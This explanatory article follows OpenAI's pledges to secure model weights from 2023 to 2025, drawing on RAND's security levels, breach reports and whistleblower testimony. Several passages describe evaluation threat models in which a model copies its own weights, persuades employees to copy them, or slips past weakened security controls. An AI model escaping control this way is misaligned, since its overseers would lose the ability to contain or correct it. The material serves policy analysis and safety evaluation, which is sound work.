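# OpenAI's pledge to secure the weights of its most capable models

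## What OpenAI promised in December 2023

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has publicly committed to protecting its most capable AI models from theft. The commitment first appeared on 18 December 2023 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a 27-page policy on how the company would test its models for catastrophic dangers and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI wrote that by the time a model reached a danger rating of "high", the company would have hardened its security so that nobody could get round the model's safeguards by stealing the model. The framework did little to settle what OpenAI would disclose about keeping this commitment or what outsiders could check.

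### Model weights and why theft matters

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, many billions of them in a big model. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, explained why they attract thieves. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), by the estimate RAND used. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but that contains far less information, and it may be possible to work it out from the structure of the weights.

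Most of the safeguards that stop a commercial model from helping with a crime work only while the developer runs it. The developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines. The stolen copy would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that with some further training. The developer also can't recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

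Security specialists call this kind of unauthorised copying exfiltration. An outside hacker or an employee might do it, and OpenAI also planned for the possibility that the model itself might copy its own weights.

### A scale for security

How much protection weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password theft and bribery to armed break-in. They then defined five security levels, based on how strong an attacker a system can withstand.

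| Level | What the system can likely stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations with ample means, disgruntled employees |
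| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than a hundred times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND considered insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. No one could reach SL5 in mid-2024, and RAND thought doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

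RAND did not specify which level a given model needs. OpenAI wrote its pledge some months before RAND finalized the scale, and did not commit in 2023 to meeting any of its levels. The scale is still useful for comparing promises and practices.

### Earlier assurances

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies agreed under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. This meant limiting access to staff whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats and keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitment, which OpenAI republished in *Moving AI governance forward*, covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it included no mechanism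 for monitoring.

That October, OpenAI (2023) described its practice in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit. It distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft, its technology partner, and let other outsiders use the models only through its own service. It ran penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and hired outside firms for some of them. It also underwent SOC 2 Type 2 audits, a standard examination of whether a company's security controls work over a period of months, and offered rewards to people who report flaws. Outside reviews and such rewards first appear on RAND's list at SL2, but having them does not put OpenAI at that level, because a level requires every measure on its list.

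### The Asset Protection baseline

The December framework went further than either document because it tied security to how dangerous a model was. OpenAI planned to rate each of its most advanced models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; and model autonomy. "Cybersecurity" here means the model's ability to attack computers, not OpenAI's ability to defend its own. A new Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, which had four members at launch, was responsible for the ratings, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

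OpenAI (2023) set a demanding threshold for High. In cybersecurity, a model qualified if it could, for example, develop working demonstrations of valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help. In the weapons category, it qualified if it meaningfully helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat. In persuasion, it would match a "country-wide change agent". In autonomy, it would carry out open-ended research tasks on the company's real code that brought AI systems significantly closer to improving themselves.

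The security pledge appears under "Asset Protection", one of three "safety baselines". It covers any model that reaches, or is forecast to reach, High risk or worse before safeguards in any of the four categories. OpenAI promised to have the protection in place "by the time we hit" that level. This could be well before release, since OpenAI intended to test models during training as well as after it, including whenever effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. A half-trained model that tested at High would need the protection immediately. OpenAI acknowledged that steps such as hardening security "require adequate lead time to implement", which was why it invested in forecasts.

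The pledge is less definite about what had to be ready by the deadline. OpenAI promised to harden security "in a way that is designed to prevent" anyone from circumventing its safeguards through exfiltration. The next sentence defines this as network and compute controls "designed to help prevent" theft or exploitation, which is slightly weaker wording. Both phrases describe the purpose of the controls without guaranteeing a result, so neither a theft nor years without a known theft would by itself prove whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

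OpenAI's own Security team would both build the defences and decide whether they were good enough, since the promised controls were those "assessed and implemented by the Security team". A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across OpenAI, would review the risk ratings and recommend action. The chief executive or a delegate would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision. But the leadership could also act without the group, and no outside body had a role in the process.

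OpenAI then named three measures that hardening "might require":

- tighter compartments inside the company, with access to weights and algorithmic secrets restricted to a named set of people and subject to strict approval;
- running the model only in restricted environments, under strong technical controls;
- giving information security controls a higher priority.

Restricting access to named people is the most concrete of these measures, and it matches a step that RAND considered critical against insiders. However, OpenAI didn't say how many people would have access, and RAND's experts disagreed about the right number. Some insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Giving security controls a higher priority is barely a measure, because outsiders, and perhaps even people inside OpenAI, couldn't tell when the company had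 done it. The whole list was also optional, since OpenAI said only that it "might" take these measures.

In its other two baselines, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose risk stayed above Medium after safeguards, and not to keep developing one whose risk stayed above High, except to make it safer. OpenAI did not attach a similar halt to the Asset Protection baseline, or say what would happen if a model reached High before the security was ready.

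### Two ratings, two dangers

OpenAI planned to run each evaluation twice, first without the model's safeguards and then with them. The first run would give a pre-mitigation risk rating, based on the highest-risk version of the model its staff could produce, including copies specially trained for the misuse being tested. OpenAI would use this rating to "guide the level of our security efforts". The second run would give a post-mitigation risk rating, and permission to deploy the model would depend on it.

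The split follows from the access each kind of adversary gets. A paying customer uses the model behind OpenAI's filters and monitoring, so the rating with safeguards is the right measure of the danger from release. A thief gets roughly the model that the Preparedness team tested before anyone added safeguards, and may well train it further for their own purposes.

Suppose a new model without safeguards can give a person with one undergraduate biology course real help towards a biological weapon, so it rates High. OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests, adds filters, and tests it again. This time it rates Medium, so OpenAI may release it. OpenAI must still harden the weights against theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. The same requirement would apply to a High model that OpenAI never released.

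### The nearest OpenAI came to naming an attacker

The framework describes the people its baseline should keep out only in two hypothetical cases on its last full page.

In the first case, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model rates High for persuasion. This triggers the deployment and security baselines, and OpenAI wrote that security must now prevent exfiltration by "relevant actors", who would likely include "foreign disinformation groups". In the second case, a better prompting technique leads the team to expect Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, and the company responds with measures against exfiltration by "all newly relevant actors".

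OpenAI seems to have meant that protection should hold against whoever would want a particular model, which depends on what the model can do. That is sensible, but it specifies very little. A disinformation group could be a small contractor or an arm of a major intelligence service, which would put it anywhere from SL2 to SL5 on RAND's scale. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI gave Russian disinformation groups as an example of low-level, potentially state, actors who rely on phishing and purchased tools. If it meant the same groups here, the one attacker it named was fairly weak. "All newly relevant actors" sounds much broader, and for a model with Critical hacking skills it ought to include leading states, though OpenAI did not say so.

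The persuasion case also fits poorly with the deadline. The teams begin to discuss what protection the model needs when it has already been trained and rates High. On a strict reading, the baseline required that protection to be in place by then. The cybersecurity case, with its six months' notice, better shows how the pledge was supposed to work.

OpenAI also considered in some detail the possibility that a model might steal its own weights. A model that could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" would count as Critical for autonomy, and the framework's sample tests included whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights or break through any important layer of the defences around them. This is the closest the document comes to a test of security, but the rating depends on OpenAI's defences as well as on the model, so stronger security could move the same model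 below Critical.

### What the text left open

Because the pledge named no adversary, there could be no agreed test of whether OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI did not promise, for example, that a hired team with a given budget would fail to reach the weights, or that its controls would meet a published standard. RAND, which cited the framework, wrote in 2024 that company policies of this type had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures".

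OpenAI's promise of audits fell well short of a clear duty to have outsiders inspect its security. It promised independent audits of its risk evaluations "(and corresponding mitigations)", and since it listed hardened security among its mitigations elsewhere, the audits would arguably cover security. But their stated purpose was accurate reporting of evaluation results, the Safety Advisory Group would decide how often they took place, and both hypothetical scenarios include the proviso "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI also did not commit to publishing its reports and decisions, which would be visible to the board and, with redactions, to staff. Microsoft, which also held weights, does not appear in the baseline.

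Some of this reticence is defensible. A detailed account of a company's defences helps attackers, and RAND accepted that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share. Yet a company can name the class of attacker it means to stop without revealing how. Anthropic, a rival developer, had done so in September 2023. Akash noted in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024) that, for models at its third safety level, Anthropic promised that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and that states could do so only at significant expense. Akash urged OpenAI to add a section on protecting weights, with defences that would stop non-state attackers before any model reached High and states before any reached Critical.

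### First reactions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who later ran AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety, responded on the day the framework was published. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023), he approved of making test results determine what a company must do, and called it "a good day for AI safety". He wrote of the security pledge: "Details basically unspecified for now." A day later he withdrew most of his praise because he had come to think the thresholds for High and Critical were far too high. He was criticizing the framework as a whole, but the High threshold also triggers the security hardening, so if it is set too high, the hardening will come too late to prevent theft.

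Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleased that the document existed but found it "very vague" in several places. He liked the words "or are forecasted to reach", which oblige the company to act early, but disliked "might" in the list of measures. He also saw no reason to wait for a High rating before restricting access to the weights, and wrote that OpenAI should have done so several years ago and should do so now. He argued that OpenAI had the most to lose because its models were the most capable, and that the theft of its next model would be damaging even if that model rated below High in every category. A hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum earlier in 2023, but the public did not learn of it until 2024. Mowshowitz also thought that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit. That is a lot to ask, because the clause leaves the company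 to judge its own compliance.

OpenAI's answer to complaints about vagueness was that the document was a beta, as labelled in its title. OpenAI called it a "living document" and described its risk thresholds as "speculative" because the study of catastrophic risk was young, and it expected to refine them. This is a reasonable excuse for uncertain thresholds but a weaker one for the security clause, since protecting valuable secrets from thieves and spies was an old discipline in 2023. OpenAI gave no separate reason for not specifying which attackers its security had to withstand or how it would be tested. Under the framework, staff who wanted a change had to submit new wording to the Safety Advisory Group, with the evidence for and against it. The leadership then decided, subject to the board. OpenAI could therefore rewrite the pledge on its own authority, as it did in April 2025.

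## What became known about OpenAI's security in 2024

OpenAI did not change the pledge's wording for sixteen months. During that time, former employees and a newspaper described past weaknesses in the company's security, while OpenAI described the defences it had or planned to build. The two accounts mostly cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### The forum breach

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's latest technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous sources,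 and The Star also ran the report, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

According to these two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. The first reason is common, since companies usually announce breaches for the sake of the people whose data has leaked. The second is weaker, because OpenAI had to judge who the hacker was without the FBI's help, and a private individual can sell secrets to a government.

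The hacker took design details, a kind of algorithmic secret that might help a rival train a better model of its own, but running GPT-4 would require its weights. Even stolen weights might have done limited harm at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Some OpenAI employees still worried that China could break in the same way and steal technology that would matter more later.

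The breach happened months before OpenAI made its pledge, so it didn't break the pledge. It is evidence of the state of OpenAI's security before then, and of how little outsiders could expect to hear about breaches. OpenAI signed the White House commitment, described its security for the UK summit and published its framework before the public knew of the breach. The pledge did not require OpenAI to disclose a theft, even of a High model's weights. No theft has been reported since, but that is weak reassurance, because this breach stayed out of the press for over a year after executives described it to a room full of employees.

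### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

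OpenAI and Aschenbrenner disagree about why he was fired. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked internal information, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about future safety and security needs, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that colleagues shared documents like this all the time. By his account, when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that it would only have given him a warning if it had not already warned him about the security memo.

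OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for its June article, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", but that it disagreed with many of the claims he had made since. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) gave a third version, citing a report by The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists.

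Two other former employees backed Aschenbrenner that August in a letter urging California to pass an AI safety bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that OpenAI had claimed to have strict internal controls despite "a major security breach", and that it had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They did not name the colleague, though the description fits Aschenbrenner, or explain how they knew the reason for the firing. If Aschenbrenner was their source, the letter adds little independent support for his account.

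It is also unclear which incident led Aschenbrenner to write to the board. The Times reported that he sent the memo after the forum breach and alluded to that breach on the podcast, but Aschenbrenner said that the memo came first and the incident a few weeks later. The forum breach may also predate his time at OpenAI. He belonged to the original superalignment team, whose work OpenAI announced in July 2023, months after the breach. He also told Patel that he was fired just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually after a year. If his contract was typical, he joined after the breach. Either the Times connected the memo to the wrong event, or some part of Aschenbrenner's chronology is off. If the Times was wrong, there was a second serious incident in 2023 that it did not report.

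OpenAI has not denied that an employee warned the board about the security of its weights, and its spokesperson acknowledged his concerns. The dispute over his dismissal matters for the pledge because the board was the last check on the leadership, as the framework provided for outside audits but gave outsiders no say in decisions. If OpenAI did punish an employee for sending board members a security memo, other employees would be slower to warn the board, which would then depend more on what the leadership chose to tell it.

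### Saunders's testimony

William Saunders, one of the letter's two signatories, made a more specific claim. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became the superalignment team, and had resigned in February 2024. On 17 September 2024 he testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told the senators that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority, and that for "long periods of time" there were vulnerabilities that would have let him or "hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

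This is the most serious public allegation about OpenAI's weights from the period, since it concerns the models themselves and comes from someone who says he could have taken them. But Saunders did not claim that anyone had stolen a model, and he did not date the vulnerabilities or explain how they worked. He left OpenAI eleven months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and at most two months after the pledge, so he was mainly describing the security OpenAI had when it made the pledge.

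If he was right, OpenAI fell short of RAND's SL3 during those periods, because SL3 is the first level meant to stop a disgruntled employee. A foreign intelligence service could also have stolen the weights without a sophisticated hack, by recruiting one of hundreds of engineers or taking over one engineer's account.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to this claim. The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was "pursuing expanded internal information segmentation" and hiring more staff for its round-the-clock security teams. Segmentation limits how much internal information each employee can reach, which is the right sort of remedy for the weakness Saunders described. The word "pursuing" suggests that the work was unfinished. Saunders predicted in his testimony that OpenAI would say it was improving, and said that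 he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five senators had already asked OpenAI what it was doing to stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited the Times report and also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month. NDTV's (2024) account of his letter covers computing power for safety research, agreements that restricted departing staff from criticizing the company, and a new safety committee, but it includes no answer about theft.

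### What OpenAI published about its defences

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to write about its security in more detail. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which OpenAI published on 3 May 2024, set out six measures for protecting advanced models. It began by explaining why weights are hard to protect. A model is useful only when customers and researchers can reach it, so its weights have to be on connected computers, whereas the owner of a valuable cryptographic key can keep it offline.

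OpenAI described only one of the measures on the list as fully in use. It wrote that achieving them at the scale AI needs would "require research, investment, and commitment".

| Measure | What it involves | Status in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip | Proposal; early versions of the technology were just reaching the market |
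| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive systems run cut off from the internet, from the cloud provider's staff and from its other customers | Proposal, for the most sensitive work |
| Data centre security | Guards, constant monitoring, two-person rules, perhaps remote "kill switches" | Mostly expectations and research ideas |
| AI-specific audits | New standards on top of general ones such as SOC 2 | General audits existed; AI-specific standards were still to come |
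| AI for cyber defence | Models sift security data that human analysts could not get through | In use at OpenAI |
| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls, so that one failure does not expose the weights | A design aim and a call for research |

A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described specific controls. An employee who wants access to storage that holds weights must apply through an internal system called AccessManager. More than one person has to approve the request, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. The storage connects to OpenAI's network by a private link, which reduces its exposure to the internet. The research environment blocks outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations, so a thief who reached the weights would still have to find a way to send them out. OpenAI also has tools to detect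 intruders but deliberately withheld the details.

These controls partly cover two of the measures that OpenAI had said its pledge "might require": restricted access and restricted environments. OpenAI had them, at least on paper, before any model reached High. But its list of protections for weights opens with "may include", so not every protection listed was necessarily in place, and OpenAI allows exceptions to its infrastructure rules where other controls compensate. It did not disclose how many people had access. Its account covers only the research environment, although copies of the weights must also be on the servers that run ChatGPT.

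It also does not refute Saunders, who had left four months earlier. OpenAI may have fixed the flaws by then. Similar rules may also have been in force while he was there, since he spoke of engineers bypassing access controls, and an approval process does not stop someone who can bypass it. Only a test of the controls could settle this. OpenAI wrote that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had tried to break into the research environment and that its own staff ran simulated attacks, but it published no results. It was still "exploring" what standard an auditor could apply to the protection of weights.

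In a general safety update issued for the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May, OpenAI (2024) wrote that as it moved towards its next major model, it would need to improve its security to "ultimately be resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks". The pledge had not mentioned state actors. This aim corresponds to at least SL4 on RAND's scale, and to SL5 if it includes resisting top-priority operations by the most capable states. The statement sets no deadline, and it implies that OpenAI's defences were not yet that strong.

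OpenAI also changed who oversaw its security. On 28 May the board formed a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of security, Matt Knight (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined the board and the committee in June. OpenAI (2024) described the security of its "sensitive model weights" as central to its mission when it announced his appointment. In September the company made the committee an independent body of the board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter and without Altman. The new committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but that power is less useful against theft, because unreleased models can also be stolen.

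Nakasone was an expert on states' cyber capabilities and could ask questions that most directors could not. His appointment gave outsiders a reason to think that OpenAI took security seriously, but they still could not check whether its model weights were secure.

The last announcement before the rewrite was OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published on 26 March. The company raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. It also hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its office, cloud and production systems. Continuous testing is better than a single test because defences keep changing, and this testing covers the production systems that the June account had left out. OpenAI again gave no results. It did disclose in passing a recent attempted attack, in which someone sent its employees targeted phishing emails.

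### How OpenAI scored on disclosure

In an academic study, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concern weights: secure storage, restricted access and the detection of insider threats. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

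OpenAI met two of the three indicators, for a score of 66.7%. It earned the points by stating that it had a secure research environment and a system for controlling access. It missed the insider-threat indicator, which Wang and colleagues credit only to Anthropic. OpenAI ranked first across all 30 indicators, with 83.3%.

The paper's abstract gives the companies' average score for weight security as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The averages differ because of Palantir, a data analysis company, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero but the tables give full marks. Counting Palantir as zero produces an average of 16.7%, and counting it as 100% produces 22.9%. OpenAI's score is the same either way, but it shares first place with Anthropic and Microsoft if the text is right, while all three rank behind Palantir if the tables are right.

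A more important limit is that the study measures disclosure, not the strength of anyone's defences. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so the forum breach, Aschenbrenner's memo and Saunders's testimony could not affect OpenAI's score. OpenAI's 66.7% therefore means that it had told the public more than most of its peers had. The missing point means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of an insider-threat programme, not that OpenAI lacked one.

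In February 2025, soon after the study's cut-off date, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* referred to "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. It gave no details, so it probably would not have earned the third point.

None of this tested the pledge, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model High. Saunders told the Senate that o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, was the company's first model to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. To be rated High, a model had to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. OpenAI had promised hardened security only once a model reached that level or the company forecast that one would.

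## The rewritten promise and the first High-risk models in 2025

OpenAI rewrote the pledge on 15 April 2025, three months before it first treated a model as High. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the Asset Protection baseline with a rule that High models need "security controls meeting High standard". Appendix C.3 describes that standard.

### How the two versions differ

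| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches, or is forecast to reach, High before safeguards in weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion or autonomy | A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| Deadline | By the time the model reaches High | "As they are developed" in one passage; linked to deployment in another |
| Required measures | Three that hardening "might require" | Six groups of practices that OpenAI "will require" |
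| Attackers named | None in the clause; "foreign disinformation groups" in an example | "External and internal adversaries" |
| Outside checks | Audits of evaluations and "corresponding mitigations", as often as the Safety Advisory Group chose | Regular audits of security controls by third parties |
| Publication | No commitment | Public summaries of audit findings, fixes and key metrics |

The new text states OpenAI's obligations more firmly but gives it more leeway on when to meet them. The words "as they are developed" imply a deadline close to the old one, but C.3 opens with the risks of deploying High models, which suggests a later deadline. If a model is forecast to reach High, OpenAI now only has to "start to work on safeguards". The framework also no longer fixes how often OpenAI must test a model during training, so a model could be High for some time before OpenAI recognised that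 it needed High security.

OpenAI removed persuasion as a trigger because it no longer fitted the framework's criteria, which cover harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to address persuasion through its usage policies, rules for model behavior and misuse investigations. These measures work only while OpenAI runs the model, so they would not stop a propagandist with a stolen copy. Removing the trigger probably made little practical difference, since a model able to sway a whole country would probably reach High in another category too. But OpenAI also stopped mentioning disinformation groups, the only potential thieves it had named in 2023.

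Nuclear and radiological weapons became "research categories", as did a model's ability to replicate and survive on its own. OpenAI studies these categories, but they do not trigger the security standard. OpenAI also dropped the 2023 definition of Critical autonomy, which included a model that could steal its own weights under OpenAI's existing security. The nearest replacement is a suggested test called a "canary evaluation", in which a model tries to get past simpler, easier-to-exploit versions of OpenAI's security controls. A model that fails against those should also fail against the real controls.

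### What the High standard contains

The practices in C.3 fall under six headings:

- **Threat modelling:** OpenAI works out who might attack and how, and reviews the answers regularly.
- **Layered defences:** these include separated networks, encryption and "zero trust" design, in which systems check every request for access, even from inside the company.
- **Access:** staff get only the access their jobs require, log in with more than one form of proof and use managed devices. Access to High models "must be strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals".
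- **Development and suppliers:** more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure, and OpenAI vets its suppliers.
- **Operations:** on-call staff respond to incidents around the clock, and testers simulate attacks.
- **Auditing:** third parties check the controls regularly, and OpenAI summarises the findings publicly.

These are sound practices, but OpenAI had announced many of them before April 2025, including round-the-clock security teams, simulated attacks and requiring more than one person to approve access. In March it had also described working with partners on zero-trust and hardware-backed security for Stargate, its data centre project. The High standard therefore largely described security that OpenAI already had or was building. Protection was likely to be in place when a model reached High, as the 2023 pledge required, but OpenAI would have little further hardening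 to do at that point. C.3 also does not specify how strong an attacker the practices must withstand, so a company could follow all of them and still lose its weights to an intelligence service.

It is also unclear whether the list is binding. OpenAI introduces it with "We will require the following practices for High capability models", but places it in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards and controls. In the appendix's introduction, OpenAI warns that the safeguards "should not be construed as a definitive or comprehensive list". This warning may cover only the appendix's other two parts, on malicious users and misaligned models, although the appendix's title mentions controls and OpenAI uses "safeguards" elsewhere in the framework to include security controls.

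C.3 is better read as binding on OpenAI. It is the more specific text, and the framework's main table requires High models to meet it, a requirement that would mean little if C.3 were only an example. Still, OpenAI could cite the warning to justify leaving out a practice.

This matters most for the promise to summarise audit findings publicly. OpenAI had promised nothing like it in 2023, and outsiders can check it more easily than any other part of the standard because they can see whether a summary has appeared. OpenAI said it would publish summaries "periodically", but did not say how often.

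### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards, and when it must stop

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI set three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
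- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that if terrorists can already download an equally capable model, stealing OpenAI's adds little to the danger. The last condition is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety", but it would do little for weight security if the rival had published its weights, because almost any protection at OpenAI would be stronger than none. The condition about overall risk would then be the main restraint, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

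The rule for Critical models is stricter than anything in the 2023 security clause. In all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and the question became a practical one in 2026. Read literally, the rule lets development resume once OpenAI has written the standard down, but another passage requires sufficient safeguards to be in place while a Critical model is still in development.

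### Tighter access inside the company

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Under the 2023 wording, the security pledge would have covered those models as soon as OpenAI made this forecast. OpenAI also wrote that it ran evaluations during training to get "early and regular snapshots" of what a model could do, which partly makes up for the missing schedule in version 2.

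Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) noted that the report relied on several unnamed people close to the company. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 but moved faster after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The company now vetted staff more thoroughly and controlled sensitive information more strictly.

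Other outlets reported more details from the same report. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* described "information tenting", under which employees may work on or discuss a project only if they have clearance for it. OpenAI had used it for its o1 model. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, to protect model weights. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* mentioned fingerprint scanners at the offices. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the tenting frustrated some teams and slowed their work together.

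If the report is accurate, OpenAI had tightened the access restrictions it described in 2024 and acted on the weakness Saunders reported to the Senate. But all these articles rely on one newspaper's anonymous sources, and none reports how many people could still access the weights.

The measures also do not prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this, and the complaint reportedly hastened the measures. Taking computers offline does not stop a distiller from collecting answers through the ordinary service.

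### What OpenAI said about the first High models

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the release as High-risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). This made ChatGPT Agent the first model to which the security standard applied.

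In the card's six-sentence section on security controls, OpenAI wrote that it tries to prevent theft of the model's weights with "access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". (Egress controls restrict what data can leave a network.) It said it also has purpose-built tools to reduce the risk that "high-risk model weights" are exfiltrated, and internal teams working on detection and response, threat intelligence and insider risk. It added that its spending on security grows as its models become more capable.

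Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI claimed to have "additional security controls" against the theft of a "helpful-only" version of the model, but did not describe them. Developers train such a version to comply with every request so that they can measure what the model can do. It would be the best version to steal, because the thief would not have to train away the refusals.

OpenAI gave far more evidence about misuse by customers. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous answers out of the product. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that each worked across many requests, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI reported no comparable test in which anyone tried to steal the weights. It considered persistent questioning of the product the main route to severe harm and did not include theft among the remaining risks it discussed.

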